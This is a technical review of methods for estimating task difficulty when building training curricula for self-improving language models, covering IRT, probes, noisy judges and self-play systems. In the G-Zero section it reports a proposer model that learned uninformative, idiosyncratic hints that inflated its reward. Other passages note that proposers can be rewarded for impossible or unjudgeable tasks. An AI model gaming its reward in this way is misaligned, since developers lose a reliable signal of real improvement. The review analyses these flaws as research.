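The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so ranking difficulty by human time would make it easier than a week's programming, which is the wrong order for a model that can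 do the programming.

### When human ratings help a curriculum

Human ratings are most useful at the start of training, before a developer has results from the model. They can separate primary-school arithmetic from Olympiad problems, or ten-second tasks from ten-hour ones. The developer can then test the model on a sample from each level and focus on the level where it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Within that level, the model's attempts are a better guide to difficulty, since GPT-5's results suggest that most tasks of about the right length will still be too easy or too hard.

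People's results still help later in deciding what to do with tasks the model never solves. If 5% of students solved a competition problem that the model has failed 64 times, the problem is solvable and its answer key is probably right. The developer can keep the problem and try it again after more training. An expert's rating of "hard" is weaker evidence, because the expert may not have noticed that the problem is unsolvable or that its answer key is wrong.

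The number of steps or moves can also measure difficulty within a single family of tasks, such as chains of arithmetic or Tower of Hanoi, if the developer first checks that the model's success rate falls as the number rises.

A problem that a model has just invented has no human results, and rating it with IRT would require answers from many solvers. Li and colleagues collected 70,000 answers to rate 2,000 questions, and a self-play system may produce that many new questions in a single run. To rate them at that pace, the system would have to predict difficulty from the questions themselves.

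## Can difficulty be judged before anyone has solved the task?

Neither success rates nor item response theory can show which of two tasks is harder if every available solver has failed both. A model that has gone beyond the problems people can solve would have only tasks like these to choose from.

For a task no one has solved, a developer could estimate difficulty by asking a language model to rate it, or by predicting it from the task's wording or a model's internal activations. Researchers can test these methods only on tasks whose difficulty they already know, so good results may not carry over to unsolved ones.

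### Asking a language model

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested ten models on 1,031 multiple-choice questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, using up to eight prompts. The researchers compared these ratings with the exam's official IRT difficulties, which come from students' results.

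With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.37, the ratings would put about 63% of question pairs in the right order. Every model rated the questions too easy, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than the best model's ratings (1.40), but it doesn't show which questions are harder. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects most of the bias but doesn't change the order of the questions, which a curriculum depends on.

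Errors were largest in mathematics. This may be partly because 62.5% of the mathematics questions had pictures, which the researchers replaced with written descriptions.

More capable models don't necessarily rate difficulty better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. Its score is 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for ratings no better than chance. The score penalises confusing easy with hard four times as heavily as an error of one level.

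| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ConvBERT, a small language model trained on labelled questions | 0.625 |
| GPT-4.1, best setting | 0.578 |
| Classifier using linguistic features | 0.549 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, default reasoning | 0.198 |

At its default setting, GPT-5 rated 89% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy, and it rated no question as hard. The newer GPT-5.4 correctly rated fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a strong solver overlooks what makes a question hard for others. In a separate test, telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its score from 0.14 to 0.43. GPT-5 was much worse at choosing the right level than at ordering questions by difficulty. Its rank correlation was 0.46, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50 at its own default setting.

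These studies measure difficulty for students, but self-improvement requires estimating difficulty for the model itself. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) gives little reason for optimism that a model can do this. In its experiments, a model was inconsistent in which programming problems it classified as "hard", even when it had generated the problems to be hard.

People aren't reliable judges either. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to estimate what share of students would correctly answer true-or-false questions about machine learning. Gemini 2.5, when asked directly, gave better estimates than the professors. A predictor based on language models' uncertainty while answering did better still, after training on only 42 questions. How a model responds to a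 question may therefore be a better guide to the question's difficulty than the model's direct estimate.

### Predicting from the text

The simplest text-based predictor counts the words in a question. A better one, TF-IDF, records how often each word appears and gives more weight to words that are rare in the full set of questions. A regression then learns which words tend to appear in hard questions.

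Lugoloobi and colleagues tested length and TF-IDF on the competition mathematics problems in Easy2Hard-Bench. Length had a correlation of only 0.15 with difficulty for students, but TF-IDF reached 0.72 to 0.74, which is surprisingly high for a method that ignores word order. Vocabulary probably indicates the topic and the level of the competition, since a phrase like "complex number" rarely appears in a contest for younger pupils. TF-IDF was much worse at predicting models' success rates, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47.

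Word counts don't help predict difficulty when a tiny change makes a problem far harder. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 43 has a simple solution in integers: 3, 2 and 2. When 43 is changed to 42, the smallest known solution has 17-digit numbers, which Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found in 2019 after a huge computer search.

More informative features often come from the solution. The linguistic classifier in the table above also used a written explanation of each correct answer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yi and colleagues that sorted 263 mathematics questions into three levels with 80.6% accuracy. Its features included the number of reasoning steps, which is unknown until someone solves the problem.

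### Reading difficulty from activations

When a language model processes a question, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that turns one of these lists, h, into a predicted difficulty:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here d is the length of the list. The developer chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared errors on questions of known difficulty, then tests the formula on other questions. The language model doesn't change. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so a prediction only requires the model to process the question once, rather than attempt it many times.

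Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. The best probe for competition problems with ratings based on students' results reached a correlation of 0.88, while the best for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with ratings based on other models' results, reached 0.58. Because the two sets of ratings cover different questions, this gap doesn't show that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. GSM8K problems may be too similar in difficulty to rank well.

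Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model through reinforcement learning. Probes for student difficulty held steady or improved, while those for model-based difficulty got worse, by up to half in some layers. They conclude that human ratings are the more stable signal. But the model-based ratings measured difficulty for a fixed group of older models, and a model in training may resemble them less and less.

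Lugoloobi and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2026, using the same competition problems for both kinds of difficulty and each model's own success rate:

| Predictor | Correlation with difficulty for students | Correlation with the model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |
| TF-IDF | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |

By the same conversion as before, probes of the model's activations would put 82–84% of pairs of tasks in the right order of difficulty for teenage students, but only 64–73% in the right order for the model itself. The probe for the model's own difficulty still predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did.

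### Do stronger reasoners become harder to predict?

The probe's predictions became less accurate as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer. Their correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Over the same range, the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 84% when its most common answer out of five was used.

One explanation is that models that reason at length can try several approaches and correct their mistakes, so their success depends more on what they find while reasoning. The activations at the end of the question can't include what the model finds later. If this is right, prediction gets worse as models improve. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) likewise found that difficulty was no easier to predict from the prompt in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning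 training.

Sampling noise may account for part of the fall. Each success rate for gpt-oss-20b came from only five attempts, so it could take just six values, and at high effort many questions must have tied at five out of five. If three-quarters of the questions did, and the rest were spread evenly over the other five values, even a predictor that ranked every question correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.76.

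The correlations for the text-based predictors also fell between low and high effort, from 0.42 to 0.25 for TF-IDF and from 0.30 to 0.19 for length. Neither method uses activations, so at least some of the decline must come from the success rates they were used to predict.

The decline also depends on the dataset. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained other probes to predict whether the most common answer would be correct, and scored them by the chance that a probe ranked a solved question above a failed one. The average score over three mathematics datasets fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but one dataset had only 30 test questions, and the model failed just one or two of them at high effort. Without that dataset, the average fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On MATH, the largest dataset, the score stayed at about 0.85.

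Noise can't explain the whole gap between student difficulty and model difficulty, though. The smaller Qwen models made 50 attempts at each question, which keeps the standard error below about 0.07, yet their probes still reached only 0.64 when predicting the models' own success rates. Researchers could test how much reasoning itself matters by giving gpt-oss-20b 50 attempts at problems hard enough that it fails about half of them.

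Another option is to predict the length of the model's reasoning, which a developer can measure without knowing the right answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) did this for olympiad-level problems and reached correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. But long reasoning doesn't always mean a hard problem. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, warn that strong models often keep exploring after reaching the answer. gpt-oss-20b also wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

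### How long a problem has been open

For open mathematical problems, the main evidence of difficulty is that people have tried and failed. The number of years a problem has been open is a crude summary of this evidence, because it leaves out how many people tried and how hard they worked.

Many recent AI proofs answer questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao has warned that these questions vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never been studied seriously. A question may therefore have stayed open for fifty years because nobody really tried to answer it.

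Some problems listed as open had already been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution to Erdős Problem 333 in December 2025. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. The next month, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

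Neglect doesn't explain every success. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and it was one of his best known. Mathematicians generally believed his conjecture, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it using algebraic number theory, a field distant from the problem. Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had written the paper, he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

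People may also fail to solve a problem because those who know the right technique are working on something else. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model trained on papers from every field is less likely to miss such a connection, so a problem may be easier for the model than decades of failed attempts by specialists would suggest.

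The Riemann hypothesis is a different case, because mathematicians had worked on it since 1859. Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in mathematics. The proof shows that a problem can be within a model's reach even after long and intense human effort has failed to solve it.

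Human effort may still be useful for ranking problems by difficulty. In 2026, AI systems settled a minor Erdős problem in January, the unit distance problem in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Most mathematicians would probably have ranked them in much the same order, from easiest to hardest. But this is weak evidence, because the models improved over the year and different models attempted different problems.

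The length of a first proof doesn't establish how hard the problem was. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code, but someone may yet find a much shorter argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Properly testing whether the number of years a problem has been open predicts its difficulty would require data on failures as well as successes. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, each on a problem with no progress on its main result for at least a decade, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI did give a total for its October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI describes 63% of those results as full solutions. Researchers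 could compare the ages of the solved problems with those of the other 3,600 or so. If the model had solved the same share of ten-year-old and fifty-year-old problems, age would not be useful for designing a curriculum.

A record of serious attempts would be better than a date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes only those that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, with an account of why each is hard. Developers could add which models have failed and how many attempts each made. But they should be careful about showing this record to the model. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier.

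### Beyond the solved tasks

A linear probe can give a difficulty score to any question, including one that nobody can solve. For a question much harder than those it was trained on, the score is an extrapolation, and the linear relationship may no longer hold.

The probe that Lee, Yin and colleagues trained on olympiad-style problems correctly rated the primary-school problems in GSM8K as easier. Self-improvement requires predictions in the other direction, from easy tasks to hard ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They also trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on the competition problems in MATH. The scores below again give the chance that a solved problem ranks above a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

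| Model | Trained and tested on MATH | Trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Probes for the two ordinary models lost about five points when moved to harder problems, while those for the reasoning models lost 15 to 31. One reason may be that gpt-oss-20b fails only about 6% of GSM8K questions, which leaves few failures to train a probe on. The same shortage arises for any model on tasks it almost always solves. All of these problems also have known answers, and gpt-oss-20b can solve most of them.

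Before relying on a predictor, a developer could train it without the hardest solved tasks and check whether it ranks those correctly. A stricter test is to rank the tasks that the model currently fails, train the model further, and see whether it first solves the ones ranked easiest. The predictor only needs to be right about which tasks the model will solve next, since each newly solved task can be added to the predictor's training data. But if it wrongly ranks a task as hopeless, the error goes uncorrected because the model never attempts the task. A developer could find some of these errors by reserving a small share of attempts for tasks chosen at random.

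## How can difficulty be measured in language tasks that have no single right answer?

To measure a success rate, a developer must first decide what counts as a success. This isn't obvious for tasks such as translating "it's raining cats and dogs" into French, summarising a forty-page report, or advising someone whether to take a job abroad.

An automatic metric usually scores the translation by how closely its words match a reference, which is a translation written by a person. "Il pleut des cordes" and "il pleut à verse" are both good translations, but they share only their first two words, so if one is the reference, the other gets a poor score. According to *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), test sets based on references increasingly fail to distinguish between good translation models.

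The developer could write a rubric listing five points that the summary should include. Suppose a model includes each point 90% of the time, independently of the others. If a summary must have all five points to pass, the model's success rate is 59%. If four are enough, the success rate is 92% for the same model and report.

Good advice is hard to reduce to a checklist, so the developer might have a judge, usually another language model, score it. A strict judge will make the request look harder than a lenient one will. For all three tasks, the success rate is the probability that a particular grader accepts a particular model's answer, so the measured difficulty depends on the grader as well as the task.

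### What a noisy judge does to the success rate

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the answer is good or bad. It accepts a good answer with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. If the model's true success rate is p, the observed rate is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, every observed rate falls between 0.2 and 0.8. This undermines the simplest filter, which discards a task only if all the attempts get the same verdict:

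| True success rate | Observed rate, e = 0.2 | Chance of keeping the task, perfect judge | Chance of keeping the task, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 34% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0% | 83% |

These figures are for eight attempts. More attempts reduce sampling error but make this filter worse, because the judge has more chances to make at least one mistake. With 64 attempts, the filter keeps almost everything.

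A filter that keeps only observed rates between 0.3 and 0.7 does better. With eight attempts per task, it keeps about 20% of the impossible tasks and 71% of those with a true rate of 0.5. But if impossible tasks outnumber the others nine to one, they still make up 72% of the tasks it keeps.

A developer who knows e can solve the equation for p. When e = 0.2, p is the observed rate minus 0.2, divided by 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies sampling error, so a task with p = 0.5 needs about 2.8 times as many attempts to reach the same precision as it would if e were 0.

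This correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that accepts the same fluent but wrong answer every time will give an impossible task a success rate of 1, and further attempts won't reveal the mistake. The judge may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it accepts 30% of bad answers but rejects 5% of good ones, impossible tasks have an observed success rate of 0.3 and trivial ones 0.95. The impossible tasks then look much more suitable for training.

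### Measures that use labels

Earlier researchers avoided judges by studying language tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced pointwise V-information, which measures how much a text helps a type of model predict its label. They train one model, g′, on the texts and labels. They train another, g, on the labels with the texts removed, so it learns only how common each label is. For text x with label y,

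PVI = log₂ g′(y given x) − log₂ g(y)

Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive and half are negative, so g gives each label a probability of 0.5 without seeing the text. If g′ gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for an enthusiastic review, the PVI is log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits. If it gives the correct label, "negative", a probability of only 0.125 for a sarcastic review, the PVI is −2 bits. The second review is harder for this model, and using its text lowers the probability given to the correct label.

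The examples with the lowest PVI often had doubtful labels. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed" is labelled "ungrammatical" and has a PVI of −3.51. This means that the label's probability was about one-eleventh as high with the sentence as input as without it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the sentence may well be grammatical, since "chew" doesn't need an object.

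*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapted the measure to models that learn from examples in the prompt, and *Data Checklist* (2024) used V-information to test datasets for flaws. But the formula needs a correct label and a probability for each possible answer. Open-ended writing has far too many possible answers to list, and Ethayarajh and colleagues left it to future work.

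In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) measured difficulty by tracking a model's predictions over several passes through its training data. For each example, they recorded the average probability the model gave the labelled answer (confidence) and how much that probability varied between passes (variability). They called an example hard to learn if both were low, meaning the model kept getting it wrong.

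To test whether such examples had wrong labels, they changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 commonsense questions, and retrained the model. Confidence fell on the changed examples. They then used confidence to flag suspect examples in the original data, and two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest. In SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

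Hard-to-learn examples were still useful for training. A model trained on only the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test set, while one trained on the whole dataset scored 86.0%. Training on the third with the highest variability gave 87.6%. This fits the idea that a model learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right, but finding those tasks with this method requires a full training run.

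### Difficulty and disagreement

Disagreement among annotators is different from difficulty, though the two often appear together in the data. People can disagree about a task that takes no effort, such as deciding whether "Cynthia chewed" is a complete sentence, and they can agree completely that an answer is good even when few people could have written it. Using SNLI examples that five people had labelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low model confidence often went with disagreement between the annotators. Knowing how much that confidence varied during training added little information about disagreement.

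In open-ended tasks, differences in answer quality are easy to confuse with disagreement among graders. Suppose three graders score the same three answers to a request out of ten, and all of them give the first answer 2, the second 5 and the third 9. The model's answers vary in quality, so training can reinforce the good one. On another request, each grader again gives one 2, one 5 and one 9, but every answer receives one of each score. All three answers have the same average score because the graders prefer different ones.

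The average score is 5.3 in both cases. A developer with only one grader would see the same three numbers for each request and couldn't tell the two cases apart. To separate difficulty from disagreement, the developer needs several answers and several graders for at least a sample of the tasks.

### Translation as a test case

Researchers can test measures of difficulty on translation, because people have scored many systems' translations of the same texts. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's difficulty as the quality score of a given system's translation into a given language. A text whose translation scores 60 out of 100 is harder than one whose translation scores 90.

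They tested predictors on texts from a 2024 translation competition with 11 language pairs. For each system, they compared the predicted order of difficulty with the order from human scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. This converts directly into the share of pairs in the right order, leaving ties aside:

| Predictor | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | −0.040 | 48% |
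| GPT-4o's rating of the text | 0.077 | 54% |
| Text length | 0.121 | 56% |
| Automatic scores for four other models' translations | 0.177 | 59% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 59% |
| Human scores, averaged over systems and languages | 0.224 | 61% |

Sentinel-src-24 is a model trained on human scores from earlier competitions to predict translation quality from the source text alone. It did best of the predictors, but only slightly better than counting words. The last row uses the human scores that the others try to predict, yet it puts only 61% of pairs in the right order, which suggests that no single difficulty rating per text could do much better. Averaging the human scores separately for each target language raises the figure to 65%.

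The rest of the variation comes from differences between systems and from inconsistent human scoring. The target language matters because a translator has to understand the source and then transfer it into another language, as *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) explains. A rating based on the source alone can capture the difficulty of the transfer only as an average across target languages.

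One of the texts that the Sentinel predictor rated hardest was "City get a nice easy draw at home". It is short, but the translator has to recognise that City is a football club and that a draw here decides whom the club plays. Yet the predictor relies heavily on length. Its ratings correlated with text length at 0.66, while difficulty based on human scores correlated with length at 0.22. A curriculum that used these ratings would favour long texts more than it should.

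This bias could get worse if a model wrote texts to get high difficulty ratings. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a method that does this using an earlier version of Sentinel. The researchers note that checking the results with Sentinel would be circular, so they had three other models translate the texts and assessed the translations with different metrics and human judgement. A self-play loop often lacks such a check, because the same measure is used to reward the proposer and to judge whether its tasks are getting harder.

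### Self-play without a verifier

R-Zero's majority vote doesn't work for open-ended requests, since two good emails rarely match word for word. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, instead estimate difficulty from how much a hint changes the solver's answer. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the solver answers the request without the hint. The system then calculates how likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint:

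δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

Like pointwise V-information, this measure compares a model's probabilities with and without a piece of text, but it needs no correct answer. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. In one example, the request is for an email asking a non-profit to fund school art programmes, and the hint is to open with an anecdote or statistic and present the money as an investment. Its δ is 0.056, so the hint made each token of the original email about 5% less likely on average.

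The solver then answers again with the hint and is trained to prefer the second answer to the first. After two rounds, the average score on seven measures of chat, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both gains are small, and each comes from a single training run.

A high δ shows that a hint changes the answer, but not whether it improves it. If the hint were "reply in Spanish", an English answer would become extremely unlikely, however easy the request. Among the pairs used for training, δ was higher on average for writing (0.060) and explanation (0.058) than for mathematics (0.045) and code (0.040). Writing may have been harder for the model, or it may allow more ways to say the same thing. When choosing training data, Huang and colleagues discard the half with the highest δ, partly because those hints may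 give away the answer.

In an exploratory third round with Llama, the solver's answers became so short that the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the proposer, which had learned to write "increasingly idiosyncratic" hints that raised δ without being informative, and partly to the solver's training objective, which favored short answers.

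*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge along with the proposer and solver. For each request, the judge gives several answers a score from 0 to 1 each, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition. After updating the proposer, the system collects new requests and trains the solver on those where the judge's scores vary most.

These two rules favour different requests. If five answers all score 0.1, the proposer receives a reward of 0.9 before the penalty, but the scores have no spread, so the solver is unlikely to train on that request. If the answers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the proposer receives 0.5, but the request is a strong candidate for training. The spread rule therefore removes many of the contradictory or impossible requests that the proposer's reward encourages. It can't remove requests whose scores vary because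 the judge reacts to superficial differences in style.

| Qwen3-4B | 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 3 open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while G-Zero and R-Zero peaked after two. With a fixed judge, J-Zero improved at almost the same rate for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what this judge could distinguish. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, the open-ended score rose only from 16.97 to 17.32.

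To train the judge without human labels, the system ranks answers by how it produced them. It assumes that the solver answers better than the proposer, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Claude preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those early labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round onwards, it preferred the assembled answer more than half the time. The judge also began as an existing reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, so the loop didn't have to learn human preferences from scratch.

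The choice of grader also affects the reported scores. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B before further training scored 8.94 in the G-Zero experiments and 12.93 in the J-Zero experiments. The two teams used different judge models, though other settings may also have differed. The 3.99-point gap is larger than G-Zero's gain with Llama on the same test.

Another approach is to trust the judge less when it seems unsure. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, describe COSE, in which one model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. For a question in the correct format, the proposer's reward is

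(v + 4p(1 − p)) / 2

Here v is the model's rating of the question's validity and p is its average rating of the answers, both from 0 to 1. The second term is largest when p is 0.5. COSE also estimates the model's confidence in each rating from how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and gives uncertain ratings less weight in training. In one example, the solver miscalculated how long a leaking tank takes to fill, and the judge rated the answer 0.55 with low confidence. That answer got a training weight of 0.10, compared with 0.67 for a correct answer to another question.

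The proposer can still be rewarded for a question whose answers the judge can't assess, as if the question had the right difficulty. If the judge rates every answer 0.5 because it can't assess any of them, the second term of the reward reaches its maximum. A question of doubtful validity (v = 0.5) would then earn 0.75, while a valid question that the model never solves earns 0.5. The judge's confidence doesn't correct this, because COSE weights the proposer's training only by confidence in the validity rating.

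The confidence measure is also not very sensitive, because it compares the model's uncertainty with an even spread over its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge evenly split between two verdicts would still have a confidence of about 0.94 at the verdict token, and averaging over the rest of its feedback would hide that small drop. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that confident judgements can also be wrong.

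The COSE experiments covered reasoning, mathematics and code, but not open-ended writing. Removing the confidence weights from training lowered Qwen3-0.6B's mathematics score from 79.64 to 69.28. Choosing practice questions by 1 − p, which favours the hardest ones, instead of by 4p(1 − p) lowered Llama-3.2-3B's general reasoning score by more than two points.

With the full method, Qwen3-0.6B's average on ten general reasoning benchmarks rose from 46.6 to 86.5, while its score on code rose only from 44.12 to 48.33. Wei and colleagues attribute such differences to code's more reliable feedback, which leaves less for confidence weighting to improve. But a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, graded the reasoning answers, while automatic tests graded the code. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from answers that the grader accepts more readily. Several of the reasoning benchmarks are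 multiple-choice, so comparing the chosen options directly with the answer key would show how much of the gain on those benchmarks came from the grader.

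## Does training on easier tasks prepare a model for harder ones?

Training a model on easy tasks before hard ones only makes sense if practice at one level improves performance at the next, as it did when Lee and colleagues made problems one digit longer each round. Without that improvement, a measure of difficulty is useless for a curriculum, even if it ranks tasks correctly. For ordinary mathematics and language tasks, researchers disagree about how far practice transfers.

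Some find that easy tasks are nearly enough. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples to learn from. They calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples)

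Suppose a model's accuracy on hard problems is 40% with no training examples, 58% after training on easy examples, and 60% after training on hard ones. Easy examples then provide 18 of the 20 percentage points gained from hard examples, or 90% of the benefit. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) got good results on harder problems using human solutions to easy problems only.

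Other papers favour training on hard tasks, including *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025). Ding et al. and Kordi et al. found that neither training on easy tasks nor training on hard tasks transfers well across the full range of difficulty.

| Study | Difficulty measure | Training method | Result |
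|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Six human measures, such as school grade, and one based on models' errors | Examples in the prompt, linear probes, light fine-tuning | Easy examples usually provide 70–100% of the benefit of hard ones |
| Sun and colleagues | Levels 1–5 of the MATH dataset | Reinforcement learning | 34.0% with human solutions to easy problems only; 33.0% for the best earlier system, trained on all levels |
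| Yang and colleagues | Number of reasoning steps | Supervised fine-tuning | More hard data makes a model more consistent |
| Ding and colleagues | Ratings from people's or models' results | Supervised fine-tuning | Best transfer between tasks of similar difficulty |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model's own success rate | Reinforcement learning | The hardest tenth of tasks gives the largest gains |
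| Kordi and colleagues | IRT ratings from thousands of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Best transfer to neighbouring levels |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied to it.

### What the studies measured

Some of these results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured consistency, the chance that a model solves an easy question given that it has solved a harder version. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three, and the harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. When they fine-tuned a model on 2,500 primary-school problems, a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy gave better consistency than hard problems alone. This shows that hard problems help a model avoid slips on easy ones, but it doesn't show whether easy problems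 prepare a model for hard ones.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came on easy problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1–3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4–5, which is about three more problems out of 262. Their stronger result was that a separate model trained to judge solutions to easy problems could also pick out good solutions to hard ones. In programming, a judge trained only on introductory problems raised the success rate on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7% by choosing the best of 16 programs. A self-improvement loop without a verifier could use a judge like this as it moves to harder tasks.

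Hase and colleagues may have brought out abilities that their models already had. One of their methods puts about ten examples in the prompt without changing the model, and their fine-tuning used only 160 examples. They don't conclude that they taught the models entirely new skills, as self-improvement eventually must. The benefit of training on easier examples also shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. For college science questions, eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the benefit of college-level ones, while third-grade examples provided 57%.

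The results from Pikus and colleagues reflect training signal more than transfer. They trained models on a tenth of the primary-school problems in GSM8K, measuring difficulty by the model's success rate. Training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, a random tenth by 29 to 36 and the easiest tenth by 3 to 15. But the easiest problems produced a mix of right and wrong attempts in only 4–8% of training steps, compared with 30–40% for the hardest, so models trained on them had little to learn from. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, the easiest tenth gave mixed results in 21% of steps, and the model gained almost as much from it (36.5 points) as from the hardest tenth (40.3 points).

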